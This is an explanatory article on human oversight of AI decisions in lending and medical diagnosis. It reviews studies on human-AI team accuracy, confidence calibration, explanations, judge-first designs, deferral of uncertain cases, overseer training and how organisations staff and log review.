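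Responsibility is another reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a home or a chance of treatment can reasonably expect an answer from a human who can explain the decision and correct it. Software can't be punished or pay compensation. However, a lender or hospital can be liable for its system's decisions without an employee approving each one. It is fair to blame an individual only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. A loan officer with two minutes per application and a sales target has little control in practice.

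These arguments support different arrangements in lending and medicine. A refused borrower knows about the refusal at once and can challenge it, so a good right of review may be worth more than a hurried check of every file. A patient whose cancer the software missed has no decision to contest and may learn of the error only when treatment is less likely to work. A human check helps that patient only if it happens before the result goes out and the reviewer still looks properly at the image.

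## Ways of making reliance match accuracy

A reviewer can look carefully at an image or a loan application and still not know whether to believe the AI. Researchers have tried showing how confident the AI is, explaining its output, asking people to judge before seeing the AI's answer, sending them only the uncertain cases and teaching them about the AI's mistakes. None of these works reliably. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures made reliance more appropriate in seven and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

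### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

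People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
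|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People came much closer to that ceiling with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because someone who does little better than chance has little to add.

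Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the uncertainty range, −0.42 to 0.87, includes zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers also checked just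 30 papers by hand at each stage.

These averages may be too pessimistic, because most experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't show people the right answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 gave people feedback on how cases had turned out. With both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations alone, they did worse (−0.31). None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

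### Showing the AI's confidence

Many AI systems can attach a probability to each output. A radiologist or loan officer could then accept the high-probability outputs and check the rest more closely. This makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that outputs labelled 80% are right about 80% of the time.

To check, an organisation groups past outputs by their stated confidence and counts how many were right. Here is an invented system with 1,000 past cases:

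| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, is 7 points. The system is overconfident here, and users who take "90%" at face value will expect half as many mistakes as they get. The check needs many cases, because with only 50 outputs labelled 80%, even a perfectly calibrated system could easily be right on anywhere from 69% to 91% of them.

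Developers can often correct a model's confidence scores without changing the model itself, for instance by showing 80% wherever it gives 90%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did this to a model that predicted loan repayment. The calibration error fell from 6.4 points to 0.6, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. They then asked 175 online workers to play loan officers, with 35 for each version of the display. Calibration alone changed neither how much people trusted the model nor how closely they followed it. That isn't very surprising, since an error of 6 points is hard to notice in the 20 loans each person saw.

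Another version exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, because people tend to treat a 90% chance as smaller than it is. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, but that doesn't necessarily make the decisions better, and a displayed 80% no longer corresponds to an 80% chance.

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they find out at once whether the AI was right. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot. The dots gave no clue, so people could use only the AI's stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. With a well-calibrated AI, the figure rose from 62% to 86%, so the overconfidence did no lasting harm. When the researchers reversed the scale,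 so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never really learned to interpret it.

Few workplaces offer such quick feedback. A lender may wait a year to learn of a default, so its staff need calibrated confidence scores from the start. Even calibrated scores can be useless for spotting errors. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every output a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong outputs have the same score.

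### Confidence that fits the user's own judgement

Calibrated confidence can also mislead someone who already has an opinion. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance of disease for each of 200 patients, and 140 of them have it. A radiologist thinks disease is likely in 100 of these patients, and 60 of them have it. The radiologist thinks it is unlikely in the other 100, and 80 of them have it. The AI's figure is correct, but a radiologist who combines it with their own view in the natural way will be more inclined to treat the group with less disease. Researchers call the two kinds of confidence aligned when this doesn't happen, meaning that higher confidence from both always goes with at least as high a chance of disease.

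*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested whether AI advice helps people more when the AI's confidence matches their own. In a card game, 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability for the colour and could change their guess. The researchers influenced which cards people saw so that the AI's confidence matched the players' own either well or badly. Among players who started with a poor guess, those in the well-matched groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess.

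The comparison is hard to interpret because those groups had also seen cards that were less misleading or misled them differently. A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because it saw the same cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's numbers to suit how such players judged. Alignment may well matter, but producing it this way gained only about 2 points.

Alignment should at least make it quicker to learn when to rely on the AI, according to a proof in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has twelve, there are 48 combinations, and in principle the person must learn what to do in each. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each of their own confidence levels, such as "when I'm doubtful, act only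 if the AI is above 80%". The proof assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, but a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.

### Explaining the output

An explanation of an AI output may list the facts that influenced it most, or describe what change would have reversed it. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the AI's reasons are bad. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. The AI was right on 70% of the applications.

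| Help with the AI's advice | Switched to correct advice | Held firm against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard of explanations | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who could ask a language model questions spent almost three times as long as those with no explanation, and they followed wrong advice most often. The participants were mostly laypeople and the model was GPT-4, but a more fluent model could easily be even more persuasive.

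Explanations also seem to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with an explanation as well, although they had become more sure of themselves. Clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* were about 12% more confident in their diagnoses with explanations than with the AI's output alone. In an experiment on 301 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, however, explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said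 they relied on the AI.

A language model can also produce reasons that have nothing to do with how another system reached its output. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to comment on a simpler model's predictions of people's incomes and of whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers told GPT-4 to explain how each fact supported the prediction, so its comments supported wrong predictions as well as right ones. Showing people all the comments did not make them more accurate. The researchers then built a program that learned from earlier participants' reactions and showed only the comments likely to lead to a correct decision. This raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance. Building such a program requires records of how people respond to many comments on cases with known answers, which a small lender or clinic probably won't have.

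Explanations work better when they point to something the user can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Similarly, in the field experiment that showed loan evaluators an algorithm's reasons, the evaluators did best when those reasons clashed with its recommendation.

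### Recording a judgement first

If people write down their own answer before they see the AI's, the output can't influence their first judgment of the case. Their written answer also leaves a record of what they thought, which an employer needs to measure reliance.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial comparing doctors who saw an AI's opinion before answering with doctors who answered first. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after consulting it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI, so both orders helped. The paper gives the AI's score on its own as 87% in the main results and 90% in the summary.

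Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first (95% confidence interval, 1.1–16). This is evidence against having doctors judge first, but only when the AI usually outscores the doctor. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show which order better protects patients from wrong advice. They also told the chatbot to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest it didn't always do so. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

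All of He and colleagues' participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this did not protect them from bad advice. Those with a language model still abandoned most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

Experts may have the opposite problem and stick to their first answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had got wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 86% of the cases they had got right. No group saw the advice first, so ordinary expert caution may explain this, rather than answering before seeing the advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who read mammograms and then saw AI output changed 9.7% of their classifications and 19.2% of their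 confidence ratings, the latter mostly upwards. A second look without AI might have led to some of these changes.

Asking doctors to stop and judge the AI's reliability doesn't necessarily help either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared ten doctors who had this extra step with ten who did not. Those with the step diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and those without it 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors judged correctly whether to trust the AI only 61.5% of the time. But earlier research that He and colleagues cite found less over-reliance when the design forced people to think before accepting advice.

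### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Agarwal and colleagues proposed deferral for chest X-rays. The AI decides the cases where its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest. Unlike the methods above, deferral saves time.

The invented system with 1,000 past cases shows why calibration matters here. Suppose a lender lets that system decide the 300 cases it labels 90% confident and sends the other 700 to staff. The lender expects 30 wrong decisions among the 300 but gets 60, and doesn't notice because no one reviews those cases.

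Deferral also fails if the person is no better than the AI on the cases that are hard for the AI. The human underwriters at the US car lender did worst on the complicated applications that a lender would be inclined to send them. An AI can also be confident because it is missing a crucial fact.

The strongest evidence from practice comes from the Swedish screening trial, but a radiologist there still read every mammogram. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support full deferral but reuse old readings. Full deferral is therefore promising but unproven for diagnosis and lending.

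### Training with wrong outputs and feedback

Staff can learn what an AI's mistakes look like by practising on past cases it got wrong. A tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance in an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues. General training is less promising, because planted errors still misled the trained doctors in a study by Qazi and colleagues.

Feedback on outcomes can teach people when to rely on an AI only if something visible separates its good outputs from its bad ones. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, stated confidence separated them almost perfectly, and an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the outputs correctly. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with records of every decision and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. Feedback alone was not enough for the nurses who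 accepted half of the wrong recommendations, since they were told the right answer after every case.

If half of the practice cases contain an AI error but the real system is wrong only 5% of the time, trainees may finish with far too little trust in it. They need to be told the true error rate or to practise on a realistic mix of cases as well.

An employer can also test overseers by adding a few outputs it knows are wrong to their ordinary work, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. If an overseer catches 15 of 20, their estimated detection rate is 75%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 91%. A month of such tests can reveal an overseer who notices almost nothing, but the results are too imprecise to rank colleagues.

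AI might also help people judge their own certainty better. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. Calibration improved by about a third among those who had seen the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. It did not improve among those who had seen well-calibrated probabilities, probably because most of these were close to 0% or 100% and reinforced the novices' overconfidence. The probabilities that work best for training may therefore be poor ones to show people who are making real decisions.

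Any of these effects may fade or grow as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first seeing AI output from habituation, which is how much that effect changes with repeated use. If a tool raises accuracy by 6 points at first and the gain shrinks by 4 with repeated use, the lasting gain is 2 points, but researchers would measure 6 in a one-day experiment. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling" effect, the change in someone's unaided performance after they have used the tool and lost access to it.

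Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by having some staff always use the tool, some never use it, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. A hospital that switches the tool on and off at random for each patient will get a biased answer, because a doctor's habits carry over from one patient to the next. They have compared the designs mathematically and in simulations, but not yet in a hospital.

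### What the organisation has to supply

Even a well-designed display won't help an overseer who has no time to read it. The usual recommendations are to validate the system locally, record overrides and their outcomes, allow enough time for review, and let staff overrule the AI without penalty. All four are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from studies of other questions.

| Requirement | What researchers have found | What remains a recommendation |
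|---|---|---|
| Local validation | The same model can perform differently across hospitals and departments | That staff rely on AI more appropriately when they have local figures |
| Log of overrides and outcomes | A lender's records can show which kinds of override tend to pay | That showing staff their own record improves their later decisions |
| Time to review | Loan officers did slightly worse at peak hours, possibly because of fatigue | How many minutes a case needs |
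| Authority to overrule | Loan officers' overrides changed after the lender began to assess them on defaults | That protection from blame leads to better overrides |

An organisation can start validating an AI system locally before anyone sees its outputs, by running it silently on the organisation's own cases, storing the outputs and comparing them with what happened. This is slow for rare conditions. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 3,300 patients to get 100 cases, and even then its estimate of the share of cases the model catches will be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way. The organisation should check calibration by department as well as overall, and repeat the check when the supplier updates the model.

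An organisation can't detect over-reliance from a log that contains only overrides. Suppose staff handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases and overrule the AI in 80, correctly in 50 of them and wrongly in 30. They look fairly good in the log. But if the AI was also wrong in 40 of the 920 cases they accepted, they caught only 50 of its 90 errors. The organisation can only find this out by following up at least a random sample of accepted outputs. It should also record the AI's stated confidence, the person's first judgement and a short reason for any override.

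Some outcomes will always be missing. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays, though it would lose money on some of these loans and might leave some borrowers in debt. A hospital can ask specialists to re-read a sample of images that both the AI and the first reader had called normal.

### One overseer and 200 cases a day

Suppose an organisation has 200 cases a day and a proper review takes 3 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 10 hours, so one overseer can't do it in an eight-hour shift. Breaks, messages and interruptions might leave 390 minutes for review, enough for 130 cases. If the overseer signs off all 200 anyway, each gets less than 2 minutes on average.

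The organisation could hire a second overseer or decide which cases most need a person. If the AI is uncertain about 60 of the 200, a day might look like this:

| Work | Cases | Minutes per case | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Random sample of the other 140 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Recording reasons and studying outcomes | – | – | 30 |

Say the AI is wrong in 10 of the 200 cases, and 7 of those errors are in the uncertain cases. The overseer then sees about 7.4 of the errors on an average day, compared with 6.5 when reviewing 130 cases at random, and has longer to think about most of them. Over 20 working days, the random sample of confident cases adds up to 400, enough to tell whether the AI's error rate on confident cases is nearer 2% or 5%.

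The drawback is that 120 cases a day get no human review, and between two and three of them contain an error. That may be acceptable for small loans with a good right of appeal, but it's much harder to defend in cancer diagnosis, and in some settings the law forbids it. In such settings the organisation needs two overseers, and shouldn't describe one hurried overseer as a safeguard.

Time to check an AI's output is of little use to staff who lack the authority to override it. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have that authority, but a manager can take it away in practice by setting a target for agreement with the AI, or by requiring a long report for every override and none for an acceptance. Staff should still answer for how well they decide, and the fair way to judge them is over many cases, counting the wrong outputs they accepted as well as the overrides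 that failed. If only failed overrides count against them, following the AI is always the safe choice for them, even when they can see that it's wrong.
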